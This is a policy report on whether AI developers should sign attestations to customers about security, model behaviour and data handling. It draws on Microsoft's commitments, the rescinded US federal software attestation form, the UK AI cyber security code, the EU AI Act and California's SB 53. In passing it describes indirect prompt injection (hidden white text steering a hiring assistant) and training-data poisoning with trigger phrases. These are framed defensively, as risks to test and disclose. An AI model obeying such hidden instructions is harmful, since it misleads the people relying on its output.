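# Requiring AI developers to attest to the security and behaviour of their systems

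## What an attestation is and what a customer would use it for

An attestation is a signed statement that a named system or practice meets stated criteria, written so that others can rely on it. Businesses routinely exchange such statements. A food producer shows buyers a certificate for how it manages food safety, and a software company signs a statement that it follows a listed set of secure coding practices. A duty to attest in artificial intelligence would require firms that train large models to give their customers similar signed statements about how secure a system is, how it behaves and what happens to the data customers put into it.

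The case for requiring attestation starts from the view that the firms behind AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it for as long as the systems are in use. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, took this view in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). But it thought requiring certification of every AI system was impractical, and it noted the worry that licences would shield large incumbents from new competitors. Attestation is less demanding than licensing because the seller has to make a claim in its own name but doesn't need permission to sell.

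### The parts of the statement

The usual definition comes from ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard that sets the vocabulary for checking products and organisations against requirements. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of technical terms, defines attestation as issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated the fulfilment of specified requirements, based on a decision that follows a review. Requirements come first, then evidence, then the decision, then the statement, so a firm that writes the statement first and looks for support afterwards has not attested in this sense.

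Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that summarises patients' notes. A useful attestation would name the firm making the claim and the exact version of the system. It would give the criteria the firm claims the system meets, perhaps a numbered list of security controls, and the evidence: who ran which tests, when, and with what result. An officer with authority to bind the firm would sign it. It would also name the people entitled to rely on it, since a statement addressed to nobody in particular is hard to enforce. It would set a validity period, which might run until a fixed date or the next change of model. Finally, it would state the consequence if the attestation proves false, such as a right to leave the contract and recover losses.

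The standard definition of an attestation does not include a remedy. Electropedia notes that the assurance does not by itself give the reader any contractual or legal guarantee, so a customer who wants a remedy needs a contract or statute that provides one.

The standard also classifies attestations by who makes them. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces its wording, which defines a first-party attestation as a declaration. This corresponds to self-attestation by an AI developer. Third-party attestation, by an independent examiner, is called certification or accreditation.

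In this report, "attestation" alone means a statement by a person or a firm. Engineers use "remote attestation" to mean that a chip sends a distant party a cryptographically signed message about the software it is running. Such a message may serve as evidence for a firm's statement.

People also confuse attestations with several neighbouring documents. Microsoft's paperwork for its AI products happens to contain an example of each.

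A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true, and whoever gives it owes a remedy if it is false, whether or not anyone reviewed evidence beforehand. Under Microsoft's general terms for online services, a customer who sends in comments on a preview product warrants that it controls the rights to them. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what its AI products generate, provided that the customer left the content filters on. That promise allocates the cost of those claims but gives the customer no information about how the model was trained.

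*What is certification* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum, defines certification as "third-party attestation", so a certificate is the record of such an attestation. Microsoft offers customers of its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, independent audit reports and certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI.

A system card is a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Microsoft's application card for Copilot is similar. It describes what Copilot is designed to do and how it performs on the tasks it supports. A customer can learn a lot from such a card, but it may not show that the product has met any fixed criteria.

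Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* says the company takes a "thoughtful and proactive approach" to keeping its technology safe. This is a marketing claim that no test could show to be false, so customers cannot hold the company to it.

### Who can see what

A model may pass through several firms before it reaches the person who uses it. The developer trains the model, the host runs it for others, and the integrator builds a product on top and sells that product to the customer, the organisation that buys and uses the system. One firm often fills more than one role. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, OpenAI develops the default model, while Microsoft is both host and integrator. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, the default was GPT-5 by May 2026, and customers could also switch on Claude models from a second developer, Anthropic.

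Three technical terms help explain why those further along this chain know less about a model. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. API (application programming interface) access lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's computers and get answers back without receiving the weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, which changes the weights and can change the model's behaviour.

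| Role | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, weights, its own test results | Customers' prompts and files, if another firm is the host |
| Host | Which version is running, the traffic, access logs | How the developer trained the model, beyond what the developer shares |
| Integrator | Its own instructions to the model, the tools it connects | The weights and the host's internal controls |
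| Customer | Its own inputs, settings and results | Most of what happens further up |

A host that works closely with a developer can know far more about its models than one that only rents out computers. Microsoft (2023), in an update for that year's UK AI Safety Summit, described a joint board with OpenAI that reviewed models such as GPT-4 before release. Even so, it told readers to read its update together with OpenAI's own submission for a full account of OpenAI's models. Microsoft's customers also relied on what OpenAI disclosed. In its voluntary commitments that July, Microsoft (2023) undertook to point users of OpenAI's models to whatever adversarial test results OpenAI chose to make available. A statement about the underlying model therefore has to start with the developer, and everyone further down the supply chain repeats it on trust.

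Customers can also change the model themselves. On its development platforms, as opposed to finished products like Copilot, Microsoft makes the customer responsible for choosing and fine-tuning the model. Once a customer fine-tunes a model, its weights differ from those the developer tested.

The firms in the chain change too. Microsoft's data protection addendum, the contract that covers its handling of customers' data, used to give customers six months' notice before a new AI vendor gained access to that data. Microsoft cut this to 30 days in May 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land (*Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days*, 2026). A yearly attestation that listed every vendor could go out of date a month after any such notice.

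The industry has started work on a common form for the evidence that developers pass to integrators and customers. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Appia Foundation, whose members plan shared specifications for assessing AI models, systems and applications. If a developer showed that its model conformed to one module, the integrator and the customer could reuse that evidence and would assess only their own part. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the thirteen initial members. Anthropic was not, although Copilot offers its models. The value of the planned specifications to a customer will depend on how demanding the criteria turn out to be.

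### Why customers ask

Customers of a hosted model cannot settle these matters by inspecting it. They have no access to its weights, and Microsoft's general terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer a service or discover its underlying components. They can do little more than try the product and judge the results.

The product may also have access to nearly all of a customer's data. Depending on the version, Copilot can draw on emails, documents, chats, sales records, code repositories and security logs. Microsoft limits it to material that the individual user already has permission to view, but a senior employee's permissions may cover most of a company. Increasingly, these systems also take actions. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software, and counts more than 450 internal reviews of sensitive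 uses in the year to June 2026, over 30% of which concerned agents. People have less chance to correct a mistake by an agent that can send emails or change records than one by an assistant that only drafts text.

The customer, who is not allowed to open the system, also bears much of the loss when it fails. Under Microsoft's general terms, customers use the service at their own risk where its failure could lead to death, serious injury or damage to property. They must also cover Microsoft's costs if a third party sues over such use, even if the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently.

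A customer can use attestations to choose between suppliers, but only if the suppliers attest against the same criteria. A regulated customer, such as a bank, can also pass a supplier's attestation on to the supervisors and auditors it has to satisfy. Microsoft expressly allows customers to use its Copilot certificate in their own certification. Insurers want attestations too. In the Linux Foundation's announcement of the Appia Foundation's launch, the head of Armilla AI, a founding member, argued that shared criteria would let underwriters price AI risk. If something goes wrong, the customer's lawyers can check a specific, dated and signed statement against the facts.

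### Security, behaviour and data handling

The statements that customers want fall into three kinds, and evidence that would support one kind does little for the others.

Security statements describe what people at the developer and the host do to keep intruders out, such as encrypting the weights, restricting which staff can reach them and watching for unusual access. An examiner can check these controls one at a time, using configuration records, logs and staged break-ins, and can reach a yes or a no on most of them. A yes on every control shows that the firm did what it said it did, but does not prove that the next attacker will fail.

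Behaviour is harder to attest to than security, because no record or setting shows how a system will behave. Whether an assistant will refuse a malicious instruction hidden in a document depends on the wording, the tools connected to the assistant and, partly, chance. In its 2023 summit paper, Microsoft explained that its testers repeat their attacks over several rounds because a prompt that does no harm on one attempt may cause a failure on another. The evidence must therefore be a failure rate over many trials of a particular version in a particular set-up. By 2026 Microsoft judged that single-model evaluations and one-off assessments were less effective for agent systems that combine several models and tools and whose behaviour changes with use and memory. A statement about behaviour goes out of date faster than one about security, and it may never have applied to the customer's own configuration.

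The important claims about data handling are often promises not to do something. Microsoft promises that its generative AI services will not use customers' data to train foundation models (the large general-purpose models underneath its products) unless the customer instructs it to. A customer would almost certainly never notice a breach of that promise from Copilot's answers, even after studying them for years. The evidence has to come from the firm's internal records of where the data went, who read it and when it was deleted, and those records cover only the data flows that somebody thought to log. Other claims are easier to check. Microsoft says Copilot keeps its prompts and responses in the user's own mailbox, where the customer can search them and set how long they stay, so a customer can verify at least part of that claim without an attestation.

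### Microsoft's promise of 2023

In its July 2023 commitments, Microsoft volunteered to follow the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) across the company and to "attest to alignment with the AI RMF in our contracts with customers." The framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups the work of handling AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

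The statement's strong point was its place in contracts, where a false statement can have consequences. Its criteria were weak because the framework sets out activities and outcomes to aim for but has no pass mark. Two firms could both claim alignment after doing very different amounts of work, and a customer would struggle to show that either claim was false. The promise also covered the company's practices in general, so a customer would not have learned from it whether the particular model it was buying leaked data or obeyed hidden instructions.

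Microsoft seems to have recognised the problem with the criteria, at least for government buyers. In the same document, it proposed that federal agencies buy AI for critical decisions only from suppliers that had self-attested to a "minimum bar" under the framework. It suggested that a new office at NIST could set the bar, but it offered its own customers no equivalent.

Microsoft's paper for the UK summit, which answered the British government's questions about nine areas of practice, used the framework's four terms throughout to give context on how the company was carrying out its commitment to implement the framework. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) stated that the company's requirements for generative AI aligned with the framework. In that report, Microsoft was still only promising to attest, and what it promised to attest to was "how we are implementing" the framework.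 This wording is looser, because a firm can describe how it is implementing a framework without claiming to have met it.

By August 2026, Microsoft's general terms for online services did not mention the framework. The promise may survive in the separate data protection addendum or in agreements that large customers negotiate privately, but a customer who relies on the general terms alone has no attestation of alignment. The company's 2026 transparency report again describes its work as aligned with the four headings, but that description lacks the contractual force of the original promise.

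Copilot customers got the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Microsoft renewed in 2026. It is better in one respect than what Microsoft promised in 2023, because an outside auditor vouches for it. It covers only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, whereas the promise covered the whole company. Like the promise, it concerns how Microsoft manages AI, not how a given model will behave.

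## Signed statements by the developer: the US federal software form and its withdrawal

From 2024 until January 2026, US federal agencies had to obtain a signed statement about how a producer developed its software before they could use the software. This requirement resembled the "minimum bar" that Microsoft proposed for AI suppliers, but it applied to software in general and, unlike Microsoft's promise, came with a list of specific practices. It is the nearest large precedent for requiring AI developers to attest to their customers.

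### From the executive order to the form

The scheme followed an attack on SolarWinds, a software supplier. Attackers compromised its network management product, Orion, and an estimated 18,000 customers received the compromised software, according to *Cybersecurity* (2021), testimony from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Those customers could not see how the software was made.

In May 2021 the White House issued Executive Order 14028, which directed NIST to publish guidance on secure software development, including on "attesting to conformity" with secure practices. Under the order, new procurement rules would require suppliers to attest, and purchasers would be able to ask for artifacts, the records that a practice leaves behind, such as the output of a security scan. The practices came from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF).

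The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, made the guidance a requirement in memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022). The memorandum required agencies to obtain a self-attestation from the producer before using third-party software that the producer had developed, or released in a new major version, after 14 September 2022. The definition of software included cloud services, so it would have covered a hosted AI assistant.

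*Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (M-23-16; Young, 2023) required only the producer of the end product to sign. That producer was also responsible for how it handled other firms' components. Free, publicly available products were exempt because their users cannot negotiate with the producer. The scheme would therefore not have covered an official's use of a free chatbot account.

These memoranda bound the agencies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that nothing in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rules, formally required vendors to provide an attestation. Vendors had reason to sign only because an agency might otherwise have to stop using their product.

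### What the producer signed

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released the final form in March 2024. Agencies then had three months to collect attestations for critical software, such as programs with privileged access to a network, and six months for all other software in scope. The full requirement applied for only about sixteen months before it was withdrawn.

CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) listed four groups of practices:

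- The producer builds the software in secure environments. It keeps them separate, monitors access, uses multi-factor authentication, encrypts sensitive data such as credentials and responds to intrusions.
- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its source code trustworthy, using automated tools or similar processes to check its own code and third-party components.
- It keeps records of where its code and components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
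- It checks for vulnerabilities continually and before each release, has a process for dealing with what it finds, and runs a programme through which outsiders can report flaws.

The chief executive or a designated employee with authority to bind the company signed the form. CISA's late-2023 draft allowed only the chief executive or chief operating officer to sign, Federal News Network reported, but the final version again let the chief executive delegate. The signatory attested "to the best of my knowledge" that the company "presently makes consistent use" of the practices, and a wilfully false answer could be a crime.

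One form could cover a single product or the whole company. It had no expiry date and remained binding for later versions until the producer told agencies that its practices no longer conformed. The producer promised to tell them if that happened. The form thus had most of the parts of a useful attestation, but it did not require supporting evidence. A signature was enough, although agencies could ask for artifacts.

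A producer that could not sign the form could instead identify the practices it did not follow, describe how it was limiting the resulting risks and submit a plan with milestones for adopting those practices. From 2023 an agency that accepted such a plan also had to ask OMB for an extension. If the agency found the plan unsatisfactory, or did not ask for an extension, it had to stop using the software. OMB could also grant waivers, but only for a limited time and in exceptional circumstances. Agencies had to keep producers' admissions of shortfalls from the public, which made it easier for producers to be candid but left their other customers unaware of the shortfalls.

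A producer could attach an outside assessment instead of signing the form, which gave the buyer an independent check but no personal statement from an executive. The assessor had to check every element of the form and be either certified under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, or approved in writing by an agency official. Agencies could require an assessment if a product was critical enough.

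### Whether the form changed practice

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of producers' practices before and after the form. OMB planned to count the products in use that fell short of the minimum but does not appear to have released any figures. A 2024 GAO review examined whether agencies had carried out the executive order's leadership and oversight tasks, so it provides little evidence of what producers did.

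In *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*, Williams and Migues (2025) report interviews from 2022 and 2023 with 61 practitioners at nine companies. They scored the companies on 73 security tasks, from 0 for "not observed" to 1 for fully implemented. Automated scanning (0.97), vulnerability disclosure (0.86) and separating environments (0.84) already scored highly before they appeared on the form. Tasks for choosing safe third-party components averaged only 0.23. Producing an attestation scored 0.07 or 0.17 (the paper gives both figures).

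These companies had made supply-chain security a priority, so other producers were probably further behind. But for companies like these, much of the form would have recorded what they already did. Their handling of third-party components had more room to improve, and repeating the interviews would show whether it improved.

The other evidence comes from closed meetings that the Secure Software Supply Chain Center, a US research group, held with officials and companies. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) gives the most favourable account, from a March 2025 meeting with 18 practitioners from 17 companies. Some said that requiring the chief executive to attest had brought security to top management's attention and helped to change company culture, which a checklist would not have done.

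But others at the same meeting thought the wording about the signatory's knowledge left room for interpretation, and that many companies did just enough to comply. Participants also said a company could avoid attesting for an older product by not raising its version number, because the duty applied to such products only when they had a major new version. This would not have worked for a hosted service that changes continuously, because the form covered such services whatever their version. But any AI rule that depends on developers' own version names could have a similar loophole, because developers decide when a change deserves a new name.

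Officials also had trouble with the form. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (Miller, Enck and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2024 meeting of 14 practitioners from 10 agencies, where one participant said the concept was sound but the execution was not. The SSDF gave agencies guidelines without a discrete checklist. CISA had opened a central repository for the forms, but some agencies would not do the extra work of uploading the data they had collected. Some contractors' suppliers wanted more money for meeting the requirements. Participants also asked which agency had the resources to enforce attestation as the tax authority enforces taxes.

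Little had improved by July 2025. Hamer, Morrison and colleagues met 12 officials from six agencies and found that agencies had resorted to checking software with their own resources (*S3C2 Summit 2025-07*, 2026).

A few dozen anonymous accounts cannot show how thousands of producers behaved. They suggest that requiring a signature got executives' attention, but they contain little evidence that it made products safer.

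### The checks that never started

*Executive Order 14144* (Biden, 2025), issued in January 2025, said that some suppliers committed to security practices yet left well-known, exploitable flaws in their software. The order's remedy was for producers to send CISA machine-readable attestations together with artifacts. CISA would check that every form was complete and continuously test a sample against the artifacts, and the National Cyber Director would publish the results by product and version.

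None of this took effect, because President Trump struck out the new requirements in June 2025. *Rapid Reaction*, by Leiserson (2025) of the Institute for Security and Technology, explains this and adds that the government had not finished implementing even the original scheme, since three changes to the purchasing rules were still pending. NIST had also suggested further measures for higher-risk purchases, including continuous monitoring of whether suppliers kept to what they had attested. The experience of 2024 and 2025 is therefore evidence about signatures that no central body checked, and much weaker evidence about how a scheme with spot checks would have worked.

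### The withdrawal

On 23 January 2026 OMB rescinded both memoranda. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (M-26-05), OMB director Vought (2026) called the old processes "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that they had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had failed to address insecure hardware.

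Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software, and now of their hardware too. Each must write its own assurance policies to match its risks and mission, and should validate suppliers' security on the basis of a comprehensive risk assessment. The form is optional. So are contract terms that require a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, on request. The Covington lawyers who write Inside Government Contracts thought it uncertain whether, and how quickly, agencies would develop their own processes. (A separate OMB memorandum, M-26-04, covers what agencies must ask of suppliers of language models.)

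SAFECode, an industry group for secure software development, disagreed with OMB about the burden and had not found the form especially onerous, because a company with a mature security programme would already meet the requirements and have the records to show it. It had complained mainly that the form covered only part of the SSDF. Williams and Migues counted 23 of the framework's 34 tasks in the form, although the form's own appendix, which matches clauses to tasks more loosely, links them to 31.

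SAFECode also expected the replacement to create work. One attestation had been valid for the whole government, but if every agency writes its own requirements, vendors will have to prepare a different package for each, and agencies will use scarce expertise to draft them.

OMB was right that the scheme was unproven, though the government had dropped the plan that would have tested the attestations. Its claim about burden is weaker, since CISA estimated that the form took an average of 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, including gathering the data. Some cases were harder. One practitioner who spoke to Lin and colleagues had tried to attest for a build system more than 30 years old and found collecting the documents a nightmare. But such cases call for exceptions, which the scheme already allowed. The form's neglect of hardware was a reason to add hardware to it rather than withdraw it.

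A common form also helps buyers with little bargaining power. One official told Hamer and colleagues that a large agency could use its size to get component lists from reluctant vendors, but smaller agencies could not. Most customers of the big AI developers are in the same position as the smaller agencies.

### A clean kitchen can still make dangerous food

Even if every producer had signed truthfully and followed every practice, agencies would have known only that the software came from a well-run development process. It could still have had serious flaws. Officials at the July 2025 meeting compared this to a clean kitchen that can still produce dangerous food.

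The gap is wider for AI. A scanner can search ordinary software for known kinds of coding mistakes, but it will not find a language model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email. A developer could have signed the federal form in good faith for an assistant that regularly obeyed such instructions.

Parts of the form also apply to AI. Multi-factor authentication and monitoring protect computers that hold model weights as well as those that hold source code. Recording where components came from could extend to training data. However, the form never mentioned weights, training data or an agent's permissions, and its note on scope limited the attestation to code the producer had developed.

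### What a security statement for AI would add

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) is a good starting list for the missing items. The code is voluntary, and its 13 principles cover the stages from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The government intended it as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The code's duties fall mainly on developers and on "system operators", the businesses that embed or deploy a model. In this report's terms, system operators may be hosts, integrators or customers.

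The code's provisions on the theft of weights are brief. Developers must put "proportionate" protections around weights that could be confidential, and must limit access through an API so that attackers cannot easily reverse-engineer the model. A firm could attest to proportionate protection after doing very little, and the same was true of Microsoft's promise to align with the NIST framework. A customer would learn more from a statement of who can copy the weights and how the firm would detect copying. The code also requires developers to publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, for any model component they release to others. Recipients can then check that nobody has altered the component, but customers of a hosted model cannot do this because they receive no file.

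Training data needs a different kind of statement. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the data so that the finished model misbehaves, perhaps only when its input contains a particular phrase. According to the code, developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if they discover it at all. No developer could honestly attest that a large collection of web pages is clean, but it can attest that it has kept a record of the data. The code requires developers to document how they obtained public training data and how the model uses it, and recommends recording at least the source and time of collection. When researchers report a poisoned website, a developer with such a record can find out whether its model was trained on it.

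Malicious instructions hidden in inputs are the hardest item to put in a signed statement. Someone might add a line of white text to a job application telling the employer's AI assistant to recommend the candidate. The code calls this indirect prompt injection and says that developers and system operators "shall ensure" that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. No careful executive would sign a statement that literally promised this, and the code itself says elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a firm applies. Developers could more easily attest to meeting another provision, which requires them to tell system operators about threats they cannot resolve and requires system operators to tell users. A signed list of known, unsolved attacks would help a customer more than a general assurance of robustness.

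The damage from a successful attack depends on what the system can do, so limiting permissions matters as much as resistance to attack. Under the code, an AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and the firms must assess the risk of granting them. The hospital assistant that summarises patients' notes has to read those notes, but it does not need to send email or change prescriptions. If it can do neither, an instruction hidden in a referral letter can do far less harm. This requirement is one of the easiest to verify, because permissions are settings that an examiner can read. System operators must also log what the system and its users do, so an examiner can check whether the system stayed within its permissions.

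An AI statement would also need a different validity period. The federal form stayed binding across versions as long as the producer's practices did not change. That works for staff training or access rules, but a new version of a model may be vulnerable to an attack that the old one resisted. The code recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test its security again. It also recommends that they log changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers, but lets them decide whether to share the log. Customers could rely on these measures only if they became requirements.

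The table turns these items into claims specific enough to sign. The wording goes beyond the code, which sets no such terms.

| Risk | A claim the firm could sign | Evidence | Likely signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Only listed roles can copy the weights, and two people must approve each copy | Access logs, staged break-ins | Developer and host |
| Poisoned training data | The firm can trace public training data to its source and collection date | Data records, a trial search for a named website | Developer |
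| Hidden instructions | The firm has tested this version against listed attacks and disclosed those it cannot stop | Failure rates from repeated tests | Developer and integrator |
| Excessive permissions | The product starts with listed permissions, and a person must approve listed actions | Settings, action logs | Integrator |
| Updates | The firm repeats the security tests before each major update and warns customers in advance | Release records, test reports | Developer and host |

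The federal rule that only the producer of the end product attests would suit AI badly, because no single firm in a typical supply chain could sign every row. An AI scheme would need separate statements from the developer and from the host, if that is another firm. Customers would also have to track their own changes, since an integrator's claim about permissions stops being true once the hospital's staff connect the assistant to the email system.

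## What developers must already tell customers, regulators and the public

AI developers must already disclose a lot about their models under the European Union's AI Act, a group of US state laws and a US federal purchasing memorandum. The rules differ on who receives the information, whether anyone signs or checks it, and the penalties for false statements. A hospital that buys a finished AI assistant receives very little information under any of them.

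### Documents for firms that build on a model

The AI Act has its own names for the firms in the supply chain. The "provider" of a general-purpose model is its developer. A "downstream provider" is usually an integrator, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses the finished system, in most cases the customer.

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, sets out what developers of general-purpose models must tell regulators, customers and the public. Regulators can ask for technical documentation on how the developer trained and tested the model, including evaluation results. Firms that intend to build the model into their own systems must get information that gives them "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations and lets them meet their own duties under the Act. The developer must also publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

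The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that developers must give integrators. The developer must describe the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It must also explain what an integrator needs to connect the model, and what kinds and lengths of input and output the model can handle. Where applicable, it must describe the data it used for training and testing, where the data came from and how it curated them.

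A software firm that wanted to build the hospital's note-summarising assistant on such a model could learn from the list whether a long patient record fits into a single request. The list does not include who can copy the weights, how often the model followed hidden instructions in tests, how long the host keeps prompts, or the evaluation results that regulators can request.

Because the list is only a minimum, the firm could argue that understanding a model's limitations requires knowing how it failed in testing. The developer could reply that the same article protects its trade secrets and confidential business information. The article does not settle which of them is right.

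Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. This exception does not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced ones.

Many developers follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that they can use to show compliance. It includes a standard documentation form that marks each item as meant for the AI Office (the Commission's AI department), national authorities or downstream firms, so a developer can fill in one form and release different parts to different readers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed the code. A company that signs commits itself to a way of working,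 but does not vouch for what it later writes about a particular model. Neither Article 53 nor Annex XII requires an officer to sign that information.

### Who enforces the European duties

Developers of the most advanced models have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a July 2026 amendment to the Act expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

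The European Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. The Commission's *Article 101* lists supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information among the grounds, but only where the Commission has requested the information. To fine a developer for misleading an integrator, the Commission would have to treat the false document as a breach of Article 53. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing it access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so it can check a document against the model it describes.

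Integrators can also start the process themselves by reporting developers that break these rules through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). An integrator has to give its name, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and sign the complaint form. The developer does not have to sign the documentation that the complaint is about.

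According to the same page, developers of the most advanced models must also run evaluations, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep an adequate level of cybersecurity. A developer may therefore have to protect its weights well and be able to prove this to the Commission, without having to tell the integrator how it protects them.

### What an ordinary business customer receives

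A business that doesn't build on the model has no right to the Annex XII information and can't use the complaints channel. It can read the public summary of training content, but otherwise depends on what the developer publishes and what the integrator passes on.

A business's right to a model's documentation depends on whether it builds part of the system itself. A hospital that connects its records system to a model through an API and runs the result under its own name probably counts as the provider of an AI system, so it can ask the developer for the documentation. A hospital that buys a finished assistant is a deployer and has no such right, even if it uses the same model on the same notes.

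According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a model only in exceptional cases. This spares a hospital that fine-tunes a model from duties designed for large developers, but it also means that after most fine-tuning, nobody has to write new documentation under Article 53 for the changed model.

### Signed declarations for high-risk systems

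Customers get more information if the law classes the finished system as high-risk, as it can with software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Article 13 requires such a system to come with "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions for use, written for the customer that deploys it.

Article 47 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a declaration that the system conforms to the Act's requirements, and to keep it available to national authorities for ten years. By drawing up the declaration, the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance. Any importer or distributor must check that a copy comes with the system. For most stand-alone systems the provider assesses its own conformity, so the declaration is a self-attestation. It names a system, refers to fixed requirements and carries a signature, which makes it closer to a full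 attestation than anything the Act requires for general-purpose models.

But the integrator usually signs the declaration. A firm that sells recruitment software, for example, will sign for the whole product, including a model it did not train, and will rely partly on Annex XII information that nobody at the model's developer signed. If that information is wrong, the firm may have signed a false declaration in good faith.

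None of these duties applies yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Those products include medical devices.

Developers of general assistants may avoid the duties for high-risk systems. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft guidance under which the provider of a multi-purpose system, such as a language model's API or a platform for agents, is not subject to these duties if its technical documents, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. If a company broke those terms by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it would have no instructions written for that use.

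When the duties start, the maximum fine for a provider that breaches them will again be 3% of turnover or €15 million. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for supplying misleading information to national authorities or to notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess some systems.

### California's published frameworks

The US state laws instead concern rare disasters, and they require developers to publish information or send it to the state.

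California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The bill covers developers of "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. "Large" frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties.

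A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its protection of unreleased weights and its use of outside assessors.

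When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

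The framework works like an attestation in one respect. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to meet the criteria it publishes for its own conduct, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it has met them. A voluntary policy on a company's website would not normally carry that risk.

The weakness is that the developer sets the criteria. It can loosen them later if it publishes the new criteria and a justification within 30 days. It also decides when it has changed a model enough to need another transparency report, although its framework must explain how it decides. Version numbers created a similar loophole in the US federal software form.

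Nobody has to sign the framework or the reports, and they cover less than a customer would want. Their subject is catastrophic risk, which, as the law defines it, does not include the hospital's assistant inventing allergies or leaking a patient's record. SB 53's ban on false statements would not cover a developer's lie about how long it keeps prompts, though other laws might.

### The price of a false statement in California

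Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which may not exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face a penalty. Late changes to the bill cut it from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law also forbids smaller frontier developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it sets no civil penalty if they do.

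The same late changes exempted a developer's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Similarly, executives signed the federal software form only to the best of their knowledge. The exemption protects an honest developer whose tests missed a dangerous capability, which seems fair given how uncertain such tests are. But it means a customer can't treat a published risk summary as a guarantee.

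The ban could also lead developers to say less. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that a company's safest course would be to avoid talking about catastrophic risk in interviews and posts. The good-faith exemption reduces this danger, and large developers have to publish their risk summaries anyway. The objection is stronger for voluntary remarks, which a lawyer may see as a legal risk with no benefit. Developers might also say less under a duty to attest to customers, unless it specified what they must cover.

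### What "trust but verify" means in practice

California's legislature cited *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) when it passed SB 53. The report based its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains how this ethos applies to the law.

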